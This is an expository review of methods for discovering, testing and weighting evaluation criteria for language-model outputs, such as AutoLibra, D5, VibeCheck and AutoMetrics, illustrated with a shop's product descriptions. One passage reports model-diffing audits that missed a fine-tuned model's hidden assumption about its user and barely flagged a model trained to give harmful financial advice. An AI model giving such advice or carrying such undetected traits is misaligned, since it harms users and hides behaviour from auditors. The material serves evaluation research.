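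Even a well-named feature isn't necessarily the best way to score new outputs. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review two large evaluations in which autoencoders did no better than simple methods at detecting a concept the researchers had specified in advance. In one of them, asking a language model whether the concept was present worked better. They conclude that autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to specify. Once the shop knows that references to travel matter, it can write that down as a criterion for a judge.

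### Holding the product type fixed

A feature can predict a label for uninteresting reasons. Among the hypotheses about the congressional speeches, use of the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was the strongest predictor of a Republican speaker. The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers and probably handled more of the routine procedure.

If the team already suspects that product type matters, it can account for this when selecting features. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) describes two alternative changes to the second step of HypotheSAEs. A covariate is a known property of the text, such as its product type.

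One way is to compare texts only within each group. Suppose people liked 25% of the face-cream descriptions and 75% of the flask descriptions. The method subtracts each group's average from its labels, so a liked cream description gets +0.75 and a disliked one gets −0.25. It does the same for each feature, then runs the lasso on what remains. The lasso then selects sensory language only if liked and disliked descriptions of the same kind of product differ in it, not just because creams have more of it and get more thumbs-down. The method also gives texts in small groups more weight, so that a few flask descriptions count as much as many cream descriptions.

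This fails if the direction of a feature's effect differs between groups. Sensory language might help a cream and hurt a flask, and the two effects could cancel. The other way is to multiply every feature by the covariate and add the results to the regression as extra features, so that sensory language can have a different effect for each product type.

Xu and colleagues tested both methods on collections of congressional bills that they had arranged to differ in known ways. In one test, the target differences were in topics that were rare in one of the two collections. They measured recovery by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. When the topics were rarest, ordinary selection scored 0.23, within-group comparison scored 0.38, and within-group comparison with reweighting scored 0.53. The method with the products scored only 0.21, probably because the products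 are nearly always zero for a rare topic. Direct prompting scored lowest, at 0.08 even in the version that used the covariates. But when the direction of the differences reversed between two time periods, only the method with the products recovered them.

On real speeches and transcripts of mathematics lessons, experts rated the hypotheses from the covariate-aware methods as more useful than those found only by ordinary selection. These methods still depend on someone naming the right covariate, and they can't learn anything from a group in which the descriptions all got a thumbs up or all got a thumbs down.

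### Starting from written comments

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) turns people's written comments into metrics for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as shopping on a website. People read the record of an agent's actions and write one comment about it, which takes under five minutes.

GPT-4o then splits each comment into separate points and ties each one to a part of the record. For example, it ties the comment "the agent did not choose iPhone 14/15" to the step where the agent picked "iPhone 16 Pro" from a menu. The result contains the behavior, what the person said about it, and whether that was positive or negative.

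Another model, o3-mini, groups similar behaviors into metrics. It puts praise for a quick reply and a complaint about freezing in the same group, because they describe opposite ends of one axis. Each metric has a definition and lists of good and bad examples from the records. Zhu and colleagues first tried grouping embeddings of the comments with a standard statistical method, but it grouped them mostly by task, which is another version of the face-cream problem.

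A judge then scores each record on every metric as +1, −1 or not applicable. *Coverage* is the share of people's points that match a score of the same sign. *Redundancy* is the share of the +1 and −1 scores that match nothing people said. The system generates metric sets of different sizes, keeps those within one percentage point of the best coverage, and picks the one with the lowest redundancy. It repeats this with sizes close to that of the chosen set until the result stops changing.

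With 80 commented records per dataset, the best coverage ranged from 60% for Sotopia, which tests social conversations, to 88% for two sets of web tasks. Coverage was less than 5% worse on held-out comments. Removing the examples of good and bad behavior from the metrics reduced coverage by up to 30%, which suggests that a definition alone often doesn't make clear what the judge should look for. Human reviewers fully agreed with 95% of the links between comments and behavior, 92% of the judge's scores and 90% of the matches. They didn't check the grouping step because reading over 400 points at once would have taken too long.

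Minimizing redundancy is questionable because it favors metrics for things people tend to mention. Suppose an agent opens nine pages when two would do, and the user complains only about the final answer. A judge that correctly marks the agent down for inefficiency increases redundancy. High coverage has a similar weakness, since a broad metric such as "quality of the result" could match many different complaints.

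The metrics *AutoLibra* drew from comments were sometimes more detailed than categories written by experts, but they also left gaps. For web tasks, experts had grouped many failures under "navigation stuck", which *AutoLibra* divided into four more specific metrics, including recovery from errors and handling of access barriers. But because its records contain only text, it missed problems with interpreting images, which the experts had blamed for 25% of failures. On Sotopia, it found a metric for negotiation tactics that the experts had overlooked, but none for relationships or social rules.

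Zhu and colleagues also used the metrics to improve agents. In Baba-Is-AI, a puzzle game in which players can change the rules, two of the researchers revised the agent's prompt over three rounds, using 18 commented records per round. The success rate rose from 33.3% to 52.7% according to their table, but from 25% to 55% according to their text. Some of the gain may have come from the time the two researchers spent on the prompt, because they compared the revised agent with the original and not with one they had improved using the raw comments.

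An experiment with a web agent involved less human judgment. Zhu and colleagues trained the agent on the 10% of records that scored highest on the metrics, and after three rounds its success rate had risen from 34.8% to 39.7%. Training on records in which a judge thought the agent had completed the task produced no significant improvement.

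## Whether a proposed axis marks a real difference

The axes on the shop's list are guesses, whichever method produced them, and such guesses are often wrong. On the artificial problems in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, a candidate picked at random from GPT-4's proposals matched the intended difference 8% of the time, even when the prompt included the goal. Picking the candidate that best fit the texts raised this to 27%.

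### How much more often it is true

D5, the system in that paper, scores a candidate by its *validity*. Let T(*h*, *x*) be the certainty, from 0 to 1, that predicate *h* is true of text *x*. Three crowdworkers judge this for each text, and D5 takes the average. For two collections of texts, A and B:

V(*h*) = mean of T(*h*, *x*) over A − mean of T(*h*, *x*) over B

Suppose "mentions a concrete use" is true of 62 out of 100 liked descriptions and 35 out of 100 disliked ones. Then V = 0.62 − 0.35 = 0.27. A predicate equally common in both groups scores 0, and one that is true of every liked description and no disliked one scores 1.

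The 0.27 is an estimate from 100 descriptions in each pile, and the true difference could easily be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.40. The shop has only 24 held-out descriptions, say 12 liked and 12 disliked. If the predicate were true of 7 of the liked ones and 4 of the disliked ones, V would be 0.25, but a predicate unrelated to the thumbs ratings would reach at least 0.25 about one time in five.

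The score also depends on who judges whether the predicate is true. Because crowdworkers are expensive, D5 first uses a language model trained to imitate them to filter its candidates. For reviews of a low-cost airline compared with its parent company, "mentions lack of legroom" had a validity of 0.38 when the model judged it and 0.16 when crowdworkers did. The model's score was higher for all five discoveries that the paper discusses in detail. The two scores ranked discoveries in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.71), so the model's score is more useful for choosing between candidates than for measuring how big a difference is.

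### Many guesses, few texts

A proposer bases its hypothesis on the examples it sees, so those examples are nearly worthless for testing it. Suppose there are 1,000 irrelevant properties, each true of half of all descriptions. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding for all five liked descriptions in a prompt and none of the five disliked ones. On average, about one of the 1,000 will therefore separate the ten texts perfectly by luck, and a proposer is designed to find such differences.

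D5 therefore divides each collection in half, using one half to propose and filter hypotheses and the other for the final evaluation. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, also keep all the answers to any one prompt on the same side of the split. Answers to the same prompt can be very similar, so separating them could leave near copies of what the proposer has read in the evaluation data.

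Testing many hypotheses at once can produce false positives even on fresh data. The usual test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. D5 generates 60 hypotheses at a time. If all 60 were false, accepting those with a p-value below 0.05 would let through 60 × 0.05 = 3 on average. With the cut-off of 0.001 that D5 uses in its filter, the expected number is 0.06.

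A strict cut-off also excludes real differences, especially in small samples. With 12 liked and 12 disliked descriptions, a predicate would have to be true of about 10 liked and 1 disliked for its p-value to fall below 0.001.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common compromise that limits the expected share of false discoveries among the axes a team keeps, rather than trying to avoid every one. The team sorts its *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with *q* × *k*/*m*, where *q* is the share it will tolerate. It finds the last p-value within its limit, then keeps that axis and all those before it. For the shop's five axes and *q* = 10%, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. If the p-values were 0.006, 0.03, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6, the team would keep the first three axes.

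The D5 researchers used this procedure on 21 of their system's 3,296 discoveries, paying crowdworkers about $1,500, and kept 13. They chose the 21 partly because those discoveries seemed likely to pass, so a higher share of the other 3,275 would probably fail.

Pope and colleagues check more directly whether testing removes invented differences. Their system describes how a language model's behavior changes after someone modifies it. One model, the proposer, reads 20 pairs of outputs from before and after the change and names a difference. Another model then scores held-out outputs by how well they fit each side of that description, without being told which version produced them. One modification was meant to make a model forget Harry Potter and change nothing else. The proposer must always name a difference, so it still produced 135 hypotheses on prompts about personality and values, but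 none passed the scoring test. On prompts that asked the model to complete factual text, about 10 of 50 passed, and they described vaguer and less accurate answers. Training on another model's reasoning changed the model much more, and 108 of the 135 hypotheses about personality and values passed.

### True by definition

High validity isn't enough. For the teacher who compares high-scoring and low-scoring essays, "achieves higher scores" has a validity of 1 and explains nothing.

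D5 scores relevance separately, using people or language models who rate each hypothesis after reading the goal. If the goal is to find differences in style, "writes in first person" gets 2, while "argues for abortion" gets 0, however strongly it separates the two sets of text. "Uses the word 'I'" gets 1 because it isn't exactly a style but suggests one. The researchers agreed only moderately when they rated hypotheses this way, which is to be expected when judging what would be useful to somebody.

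For the shop, the equivalent of "achieves higher scores" is "is a more effective product description". Language models readily propose axes like this, and they will do well in any validity test if the judge's preferences are close to the team's. The team should still reject them, because they don't specify what the copywriting model should change.

### Three requirements for an axis

In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap and colleagues require an axis to be *well-defined*, *differentiating* and *user-aligned*. All three checks start from judges' scores of 1, 0 or −1 for each pair of outputs. Each judge scores a pair twice, with the outputs in opposite orders, and the pair counts as a tie for that judge if the order changes the answer.

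An axis is well-defined if two judges, here GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, tend to give the same scores. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. Xu and colleagues report that two models agreed on 95.3% of 600 judgements about whether a text contained a concept. If the concepts were present in half the texts, kappa would be 0.91. If they were present in only 5%, the models would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.51.

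*VibeCheck* drops an axis if its kappa is below 0.2, which is a lenient threshold. If each judge scores 40% of pairs as 1, 40% as −1 and 20% as 0, chance agreement is 36%, and an axis can pass when the judges agree on 49% of pairs. The ten axes that Dunlap and colleagues list for one comparison had kappas from 0.32 to 0.64. The lowest was for the use of personal pronouns, which is odd because a program could count them.

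An axis is differentiating if one model's outputs are consistently higher on it. Its separability score is the average of the judges' scores over all the prompts in the dataset *D*:

sep(*ν*) = (1/|*D*|) × Σ *ν*(*p*, *o*_A, *o*_B)

Here *ν* is the axis, *p* a prompt, and *o*_A and *o*_B the two outputs. The system discards axes that score below 0.05. This threshold sets a minimum size for the difference but does not test whether the difference arose by chance. On 100 pairs with no ties, an axis unrelated to the models would still score further than 0.05 from zero about 60% of the time.

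A single average also hides two different things, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, point out. They separate a difference's *frequency*, the share of pairs to which it applies, from its *accuracy*, the share of those pairs in which it points to the right model. The separability score is then:

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A difference that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.10, the same as one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time, though the first might be a serious fault and the second a slight habit. When Kempf and colleagues examined a model trained on risky financial advice, the description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%. Its score was therefore 0.034, too low for *VibeCheck* to keep it. For the shop, false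 claims about allergies would probably score similarly.

No score of this kind can reveal a difference that nobody proposed. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model trained to assume its user was a woman. Neither of their two methods detected this assumption, because the model's answers to ordinary prompts hardly ever showed it.

The remaining requirement, user alignment, is that an axis helps to predict which output people prefer. Dunlap and colleagues measure this by how accurately their regression predicts people's choices on held-out pairs from the scores on all the surviving axes. Unlike the other two requirements, this one isn't used to remove axes. The proposer is prompted to find differences that are informative about the models' behavior, and the system relies on those differences mattering to users.

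### Recognizing the model and predicting the vote

That assumption was not well supported by data from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus using votes from users. As a baseline, they asked GPT-4o to list ten common ways in which language models differ, and its list included axes such as humor, formality and conciseness. They then used each set of axes to predict which model wrote an answer and which answer the user preferred.

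| Axes | Model identified | Preference predicted | Preference, science and coding | Preference, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered, one round | 68.7% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 60.6% |
| Discovered, three rounds | 80.3% | 59.3% | 57.3% | 62.0% |
| Ready-made list | 72.1% | 61.1% | 58.4% | 59.5% |

After three rounds, the discovered axes were eight points better than the ready-made list at identifying the model and about two points worse at predicting the vote. (The paper's abstract gives the discovered axes 61% on predicting the vote, but its results table gives 59%.) The two extra rounds improved model identification by almost 12 points but did not improve vote prediction. This makes sense, since in each round the system looks for axes that explain the pairs whose *model* it got wrong. The discovered axes had a small advantage in predicting votes only on writing prompts.

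A test on mathematics problems also suggests that axes can describe two models' habits in detail without adding much to an explanation of why one solution is better than another. The researchers used only problems that GPT-4o and Llama-405b had both solved correctly, and had language models instead of people judge which solution was better. From the discovered axes, they could identify which model wrote a solution 97% of the time and predict which solution the judges preferred 73% of the time. But the judges preferred GPT-4o's solution in 76% of cases, so always predicting GPT-4o would have worked at least as well.

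A difference can therefore separate outputs almost perfectly and have little to do with quality. The shop avoids part of this problem because it compares liked descriptions with disliked ones, rather than the outputs of two models. An axis that separates the two groups on fresh data predicts the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though it may not be the reason for them.

### When an axis accompanies the cause

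An axis is *confounded* if it separates good outputs from bad ones because it tends to occur together with the real cause. Descriptions that name particular uses tend to be longer. Suppose the team likes length and doesn't care about uses at all. It could then get these counts for "mentions a concrete use":

| | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Long descriptions | 56 of 70 | 20 of 25 |
| Short descriptions | 6 of 30 | 15 of 75 |
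| All descriptions | 62 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

The bottom row gives the same validity as before, 0.27. But 80% of long descriptions and 20% of short ones mention a use, whether or not anyone liked them, so the validity among descriptions of similar length is zero. More data or a stricter p-value wouldn't reveal this, because the difference between the piles is real.

The simplest check is to compare similar outputs, as in the table's upper rows. Matched pairs control for whatever the two outputs share, so using two descriptions of the same flask rules out the product as an explanation, but not length. Both methods only control for causes that somebody thought to match. They can also hide a real effect. If people like long descriptions *because* the extra words describe uses, then length is part of how concreteness works and shouldn't be held fixed.

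People's aims can be a confounder too. *VibeCheck*'s Arena votes come from users who wrote the prompt and then judged the answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines this kind of data, in which a person's aims influence both what they ask and which answer they choose. In its case study, the researchers varied how strongly the judge's objective (helpfulness or harmlessness) correlated with the type of prompt. The confounding disappeared only when the two were independent.

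An experiment by Pope and colleagues shows that a hypothesis can distinguish two sets of outputs well without correctly identifying the cause of their differences. They gave a model an extra instruction to adopt one of 36 personas and compared its outputs with those of the same model without the instruction, so they knew the cause of every difference. They tested each persona in four runs. At least one hypothesis named the persona in every run, but only about 65% of the groups of prompts produced such a hypothesis. Hypotheses from the other groups mostly described related, less specific traits, and nearly all of them also passed the statistical test. Given one output with the persona and one without, these hypotheses ranked them correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 96% for hypotheses that named the persona. Pope and colleagues therefore treat a hypothesis that passes as an indicator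 of a difference, not as an accurate account of its cause.

### Changing one thing

A better test is to change the suspected cause and see whether the rating changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does this for explanations of a reward model's scores. It starts with two responses and a behavior that might explain why one scored higher. A language model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model scores the edited versions. The explanation is best supported if adding the behavior raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

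Testing both directions guards against the possibility that rewriting improves any description, since removing a concrete use would then raise the score too. It doesn't rule out an effect of length, because adding a concrete use makes a description longer and removing one makes it shorter. Both edits could therefore have the predicted effect on a rater who only prefers longer descriptions. The shop would need edits that keep the length the same, for example by replacing "keeps tea hot through a night shift" with equally long general praise.

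It also matters whose ratings change, because a feature can easily sway a preference model without swaying people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses rewrites that exaggerate one feature and compares how often a preference model and people prefer them, based on 100 pairs per feature. For the shop, the raters should be the people who gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If they had no real preference between concrete and vague versions of equal length, they would still choose the concrete one in at least 20 of 30 pairs about 5% of the time.

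Such edits rarely change only one property of a text. Adding a night shift to a description, for example, may also make it warmer or make it seem to address nurses. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls the ideal edit intractable and uses approximations written by a language model instead.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, try to correct for these side effects statistically. They produce variations by strengthening or weakening one sparse-autoencoder feature inside a model while it writes, and find that this usually changes related features too. To control for those changes, they subtract from the text's embedding whatever the target feature can predict, then adjust for what remains. Adjusting for the full embedding would remove the variation that the experiment created, because a good embedding also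 encodes the target feature. In simulations with known true effects, their method gave consistently better estimates than adjusting for the full embedding. However, it needs far more texts than the shop has, and simulations can't show how well it works with real readers.

### Running the proposer again

Dunlap and colleagues warn that repeated runs of *VibeCheck* can return different axes, so a second run may not find "Concreteness of use" even if it is a real difference. How much this variation matters depends on what changes between runs.

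Overall accuracy may hardly change when the criteria do. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports five complete runs of a method that derives criteria from preference pairs, with a different sample of the data for each run. Every run produced a different set of criteria, but accuracy on four benchmarks typically varied by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points.

Scores for individual outputs can be less stable. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a model wrote three separate rubrics for each programming task. The three sets averaged between 10.4 and 10.5 criteria per rubric and were similarly good overall at telling good submissions from bad ones. But a submission's score varied about four times as much between rubrics as it did when a judge applied the same rubric five times. A team that only wants to know whether its copywriting model is improving could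 probably accept this variation, but a team that uses the scores to decide which of two descriptions to publish could get different answers from different rubrics.

The names of proposed axes are only partly consistent across rubrics for the same instruction. *RubricRM* (2026), which concerns the evaluation of generated images, compares five rubrics written for the same instruction. Their dimensions had an average similarity of 0.76, against 0.60 for rubrics written for different instructions of the same type. Changing the model may have a larger effect. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which rubrics from the same model were consistent but rubrics from different models differed considerably. An axis that one model keeps proposing may therefore reflect only that model's tendencies, so using a model from another company is a better check than running the same model again.

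Two axes with different names may be the same axis. One run might return "Concreteness of use" and another "Situational detail", and the easiest way to check whether they match is to score the same descriptions on both. Pope and colleagues group their hypotheses by how closely such scores correlate. If the correlation is low and both axes still predict the thumbs ratings, the team may have found two real differences, or two correlates of a cause that appeared in neither run's results.

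Rerunning the proposer also makes it more likely that an axis will seem to mark a real difference by chance. A team that runs it five times and keeps the list it likes best has tested 25 proposed axes, rather than five, on the same 24 descriptions.

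## How a named axis becomes a measure

If "Concreteness of use" passes the shop's tests, the team still needs a way to score each new description on it and to combine that score with those from other axes. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan et al.) does both. Judges score each output on many axes, and a regression on the human labels then determines which scores to keep and how much weight each one gets.

### From a sentence to a score

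The simplest format is a single-criterion judge. Its prompt contains the output, a description of the task, the measure and a range of scores. For the shop, the last three might be:

- *Task:* "Write a product description from the manufacturer's details and customer reviews."
- *Measure:* "Concreteness of use. Good descriptions name situations in which a buyer would use the product, while bad ones praise it in general terms."
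- *Range:* 1 to 5.

The judge returns a whole number. Since the measure is only the proposer's sentence, the judge has to decide what separates a 3 from a 5. The flask description mentions a night shift and a bicycle bottle cage, and it could reasonably get either score.

A rubric describes each level. To write one, a model reads the axis together with the good and bad examples and produces five descriptions. The shop's might be:

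1. Praises the product in general terms only.
2. Hints at a use without describing a situation ("great on the go").
3. Names one situation in passing.
4. Ties one situation to a feature of the product.
5. Ties two or three situations to different features.

Under this rubric the flask description probably gets a 5. But detailed levels can also be too specific. One rubric that *AutoMetrics* produced for travel plans reserves the top score for plans with at least five local experiences and at least three links. It illustrates the levels with snow monkeys, winter illuminations and eating KFC at Christmas, which presumably came from a plan for Japan among the examples. It's not clear how a judge should apply this rubric to a plan for a week in Hawaii.

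The other two formats learn from the human labels directly. One puts scored examples in the judge's prompt. The system sorts the rated outputs into five bands, samples evenly from them to make five random sets of examples, and keeps the set that brings the judge's scores closest to the human ratings. The other format uses an optimizer called MIPROv2 to search for a rewrite of the judge's instructions that works well on the labeled data. For code edits, one optimized prompt had the judge imagine software for medical devices or autonomous vehicles, where a single error could be catastrophic. Making the judge stricter may have brought it closer to the choices of the programmers who accepted or rejected the edits, even though they probably weren't thinking about such software.

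In *AutoMetrics*, these last two formats predict the overall grade rather than a named axis. The shop could use them to measure concreteness only if someone first scored some descriptions for it. They may predict the thumbs ratings well, but the team can't use them to find out which property mattered.

Ryan and colleagues compared the formats on about 30 human ratings with Qwen3-32B as the judge and on 12 with GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the average Kendall's tau. The two columns cover different sets of ratings, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

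| Format | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single criterion | 0.281 | 0.426 |
| Rubric with five levels | 0.263 | 0.434 |
| Scored examples | 0.323 | 0.379 |
| Optimized prompt | 0.287 | 0.456 |

Writing out the levels made little difference on average. Scored examples helped Qwen most with labels whose meaning is hard to guess. For the verbosity of chatbot answers, they raised tau from 0.21 to 0.43, perhaps because the examples show the judge how the raters used the scale. For the product descriptions with Qwen, the single-criterion judges did best of these four formats, with a tau of 0.34, and scored examples did worst, at 0.15. However, the paper's table has the same figures for a dataset of medical texts, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error.

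Ryan and colleagues also tried a format called G-Eval, which averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge gives 3 a probability of 30%, 4 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 10%, the score is 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.8. This makes finer distinctions than a whole number, but for both models the scores agreed with people less well than those from the single-criterion format. The default setup leaves G-Eval out.

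### Seventeen new measures and 48 old ones

By default, each run of *AutoMetrics* creates ten single-criterion judges, five rubrics, one judge with scored examples and one with an optimized prompt. It can also add MetricBank, a collection of 48 existing metrics, to these 17. Some are simple formulas, such as a reading-level score, and others are large reward models. Twenty-nine of the 48 compare an output with a reference answer. The shop has no reference answers, so it could use only the other 19.

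Running every metric would take a lot of computing power, and the largest reward model needs about 130 gigabytes of graphics memory. The system therefore writes a short document for each metric, describing what it measures, when to use it and where it fails. A search program compares these documents with the task description, and a language model picks the final 30 metrics from the results, with neither using the labels.

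With fewer than 80 training labels, the default is to skip the existing metrics. The shop has 56 labels, so all 17 of its candidates would go directly to the regression.

The regression usually keeps five measures. Ryan and colleagues counted the measures it kept in 25 runs with Qwen, five for each of five tasks. Of these 125 measures, 103 were newly generated, and 20 of the other 22 were reward models. With the default mix, the 25 runs would have created 250 single-criterion judges, and the regression kept 67 of them (27%). It kept only 16 of 125 rubrics (13%), but 10 of 25 judges with scored examples and 10 of 25 with optimized prompts (40% each). The regression was thus most likely to keep the formats fitted directly to the human labels, although they explain the least.

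### How the weights work

The shop now has 17 scores for each of 56 descriptions. An ordinary regression estimates how much each score adds when the others stay fixed, which is hard with so few descriptions and with scores that rise and fall together. *AutoMetrics* uses partial least squares, which still gives an answer when there are more scores than labels.

The system first rescales every measure to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then looks for a list of weights *w* that makes the weighted total of the scores, *Xw*, vary as closely as possible with the labels *y*:

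maximize cov(*Xw*, *y*)², with the squares of the weights adding up to 1

Let *c*ⱼ be the covariance of measure *j* with the labels, which is positive when liked descriptions tend to score higher. The covariance of the total is then the sum of *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ over all measures. With the squared weights fixed at 1, that sum is largest when the weights are proportional to the covariances:

*w*ⱼ = *c*ⱼ / √(*c*₁² + *c*₂² + …)

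Suppose the shop has three measures, with covariances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The square root of the sum of their squares is √(0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.6. Dividing each covariance by 0.6 gives weights of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33.

If the first two axes are "Concreteness of use" and "Situational detail", and judges score them identically, they are one property with two names. Together they make up 80% of the total weight. If the proposer had named the property only once, the covariances would be 0.4 and 0.2, and its share would be 67%. The descriptions and the team's taste are the same in both cases, so the property gets the extra weight only because the proposer named it twice.

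In one run on travel plans, the two largest weights went to the similarly named criteria "Cultural and Local Integration" and "Cultural and Local Experiences", which together had 43% of the total. The default setup makes such pairs likely because it creates both single-criterion judges and rubrics from axes of this kind.

Ryan and colleagues convert the weights to percentages and call them "relative importance". In one run on the product descriptions, formatting had 26% of the weight and the strength of the call to action had 17%. Apart from the shared rescaling, each weight depends only on how one measure varies with the labels, so the 26% doesn't mean that formatting accounts for a quarter of what people like. A confounded axis also gets a weight, as concreteness would if the team cared only about length.

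The system fits weights for all the candidate measures, keeps the five measures with the largest weights, ignoring sign, and fits again. Because there is only one set of weights here, the second fit changes their scale but not their proportions. The five final weights are often similar. On the chatbot answers, for example, they ranged from 0.16 to 0.20. When they are this close, a plain average of the rescaled scores would rank the outputs almost the same way, so choosing the measures probably matters more than weighting them.

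Research on combining existing metrics also suggests that the choice of metrics matters more than their weights. In *MetaMetrics*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) used human ratings of summaries to learn how to combine existing metrics. Their best combination without metrics based on language models reached an average tau of 0.210. The best single metric, which used GPT-4 as a judge, reached 0.422, and the best combination that could include it reached 0.447.

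### When the judge's idea of good predicts a thumbs-down

A measure can also get a negative weight. Suppose the proposer suggests "Search optimization: good descriptions repeat the keywords buyers search for", and the descriptions that score high on it mostly have a thumbs-down. *AutoMetrics* discards generated measures like this one after the second fit.

The usual justification for removing a measure with a negative weight is that the weight is probably noise, which is reasonable with 56 labels. If 17 measures were unrelated to the thumbs and independent of each other, the strongest correlation between any of them and the thumbs would typically be about 0.28, positive or negative. In the run for an airline assistant, the system removed two of its five measures for this reason and used the other three.

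But a negative weight may be the most informative result in the run, because it may mean that people dislike what the judge rates highly. For example, the team may find keyword-heavy descriptions unpleasant to read. Or the labels may be at fault, as with the LMArena votes that favored unsafe answers over refusals. A generated measure called "Refuses harmful requests" could easily get a negative weight on those votes, and the filter would remove it without anyone deciding whether the votes or the criterion should change.

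Existing metrics, unlike generated axes, can stay in the measure with a negative weight. In one run on simplified sentences, the system kept ParaScoreFree, a paraphrase metric, with a weight of −1.61, almost as large in magnitude as the positive weights. ParaScoreFree gives higher scores to sentences that keep the original meaning but use different words, and people apparently preferred sentences that scored lower on it. The system would have removed a generated axis with the same description and scores. A team using this method should look at the removed measures and test the strongest ones on new labels.

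### Agreement with people on five tasks

The main test compares the combined score with human labels on five datasets. The table gives Kendall's tau for the best existing metric and for three methods that use a language model. "One question" is a judge given the same instructions as the human raters, which for the product descriptions was one short question. "Three axes" is DnA-Eval, in which a model names three dimensions and weights them without using human labels.

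| Human label | Best existing metric | One question, GPT-4o-mini | Three axes, GPT-4o-mini | Combined, GPT-4o-mini | One question, Qwen3-32B | Three axes, Qwen3-32B | Combined, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences, 1–100 | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.234 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.042 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness, 1–5 | 0.327 | 0.259 | 0.255 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.260 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions, thumbs | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.174 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.232 | 0.382 |
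| Code edits, accepted or not | 0.138 | 0.069 | 0.152 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.071 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans, 1–5 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.185 | −0.034 | 0.276 | 0.353 | 0.365 |

With Qwen, the combined score is highest on all five tasks. Its lead over the best alternative is 0.11 on the product descriptions but only about 0.01 or 0.02 on the others. The best alternative differs from task to task, though, and a team wouldn't know in advance which to use. The combined score's main advantage may be that it is usually close to the top.

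Ryan and colleagues' method failed on the travel plans when it used GPT-4o-mini. Its tau was −0.034, so its ranking was essentially unrelated to people's ratings, while the judge with one question reached 0.199. This contradicts their claim that the method is the best option "regardless of dataset or underlying model". The travel data had only 37 training examples, so the regression could easily have picked measures that fit by chance. But the method reached 0.365 with Qwen on the same number of examples, so the small sample can't be the whole explanation.

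According to the abstract, the method improves on a language-model judge by up to 33.4%. The caption of the results table gives this figure for product descriptions, but it doesn't match the numbers in the table. For Qwen, the gain is about 40% (0.382 against 0.272). For GPT-4o-mini, it is 107% over the judge with one question and 73% over the closest alternative, an existing metric. The preprint and the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, contain the same percentage and the same results, so the percentage may be left over from earlier experiments.

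A percentage is a poor way to describe a gain in tau, because the baseline can be close to zero. On code edits, the combined score with Qwen is 480% better than the judge with one question, but its tau is only 0.145.

The overlapping 95% intervals for the product descriptions with Qwen (± 0.05 for the combined score and ± 0.13 for the judge with one question) cover only the variation between five runs, not the uncertainty from having few test examples. Since 57 of the 100 descriptions were used for training, at most 43 were left for testing. With so few, tau could easily differ by 0.2 from its value on a larger sample. The comparison between the two methods is somewhat more reliable than either number alone because both were tested on the same descriptions.

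### What each part contributes

The researchers chose their settings on separate development data, using Qwen. Removing either the existing or the generated metrics had different effects on different tasks:

| Human label | Existing metrics only | Generated only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.238 | 0.276 | 0.275 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.376 | 0.308 | 0.387 |
| Product descriptions | 0.389 | 0.503 | 0.474 |
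| Code edits | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.152 |
| Travel plans | 0.258 | 0.433 | 0.329 |

Existing metrics helped with chatbot answers, for which the collection includes purpose-built reward models. They hurt results on the product descriptions and travel plans, which had the fewest labels. Ryan and colleagues suspect that many of the existing metrics are noisy on unfamiliar tasks and match a small set of labels by luck, so the default leaves them out when there are fewer than 80 labels. Scores for the product descriptions were also higher on the development data (0.47 to 0.50) than in the final test (0.38), so a team's own early results may be too optimistic.

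Combining several measures made the result more reliable on the product descriptions. The single best measure averaged 0.353 but varied widely between runs (± 0.23), while five measures averaged 0.474 (± 0.03). On chatbot answers, one measure did as well as five. The researchers chose five as a compromise between agreement, cost and consistency, though it wasn't the best number on any task. They didn't vary how the measures were weighted, so the experiments don't show whether partial least squares works better than a plain average.

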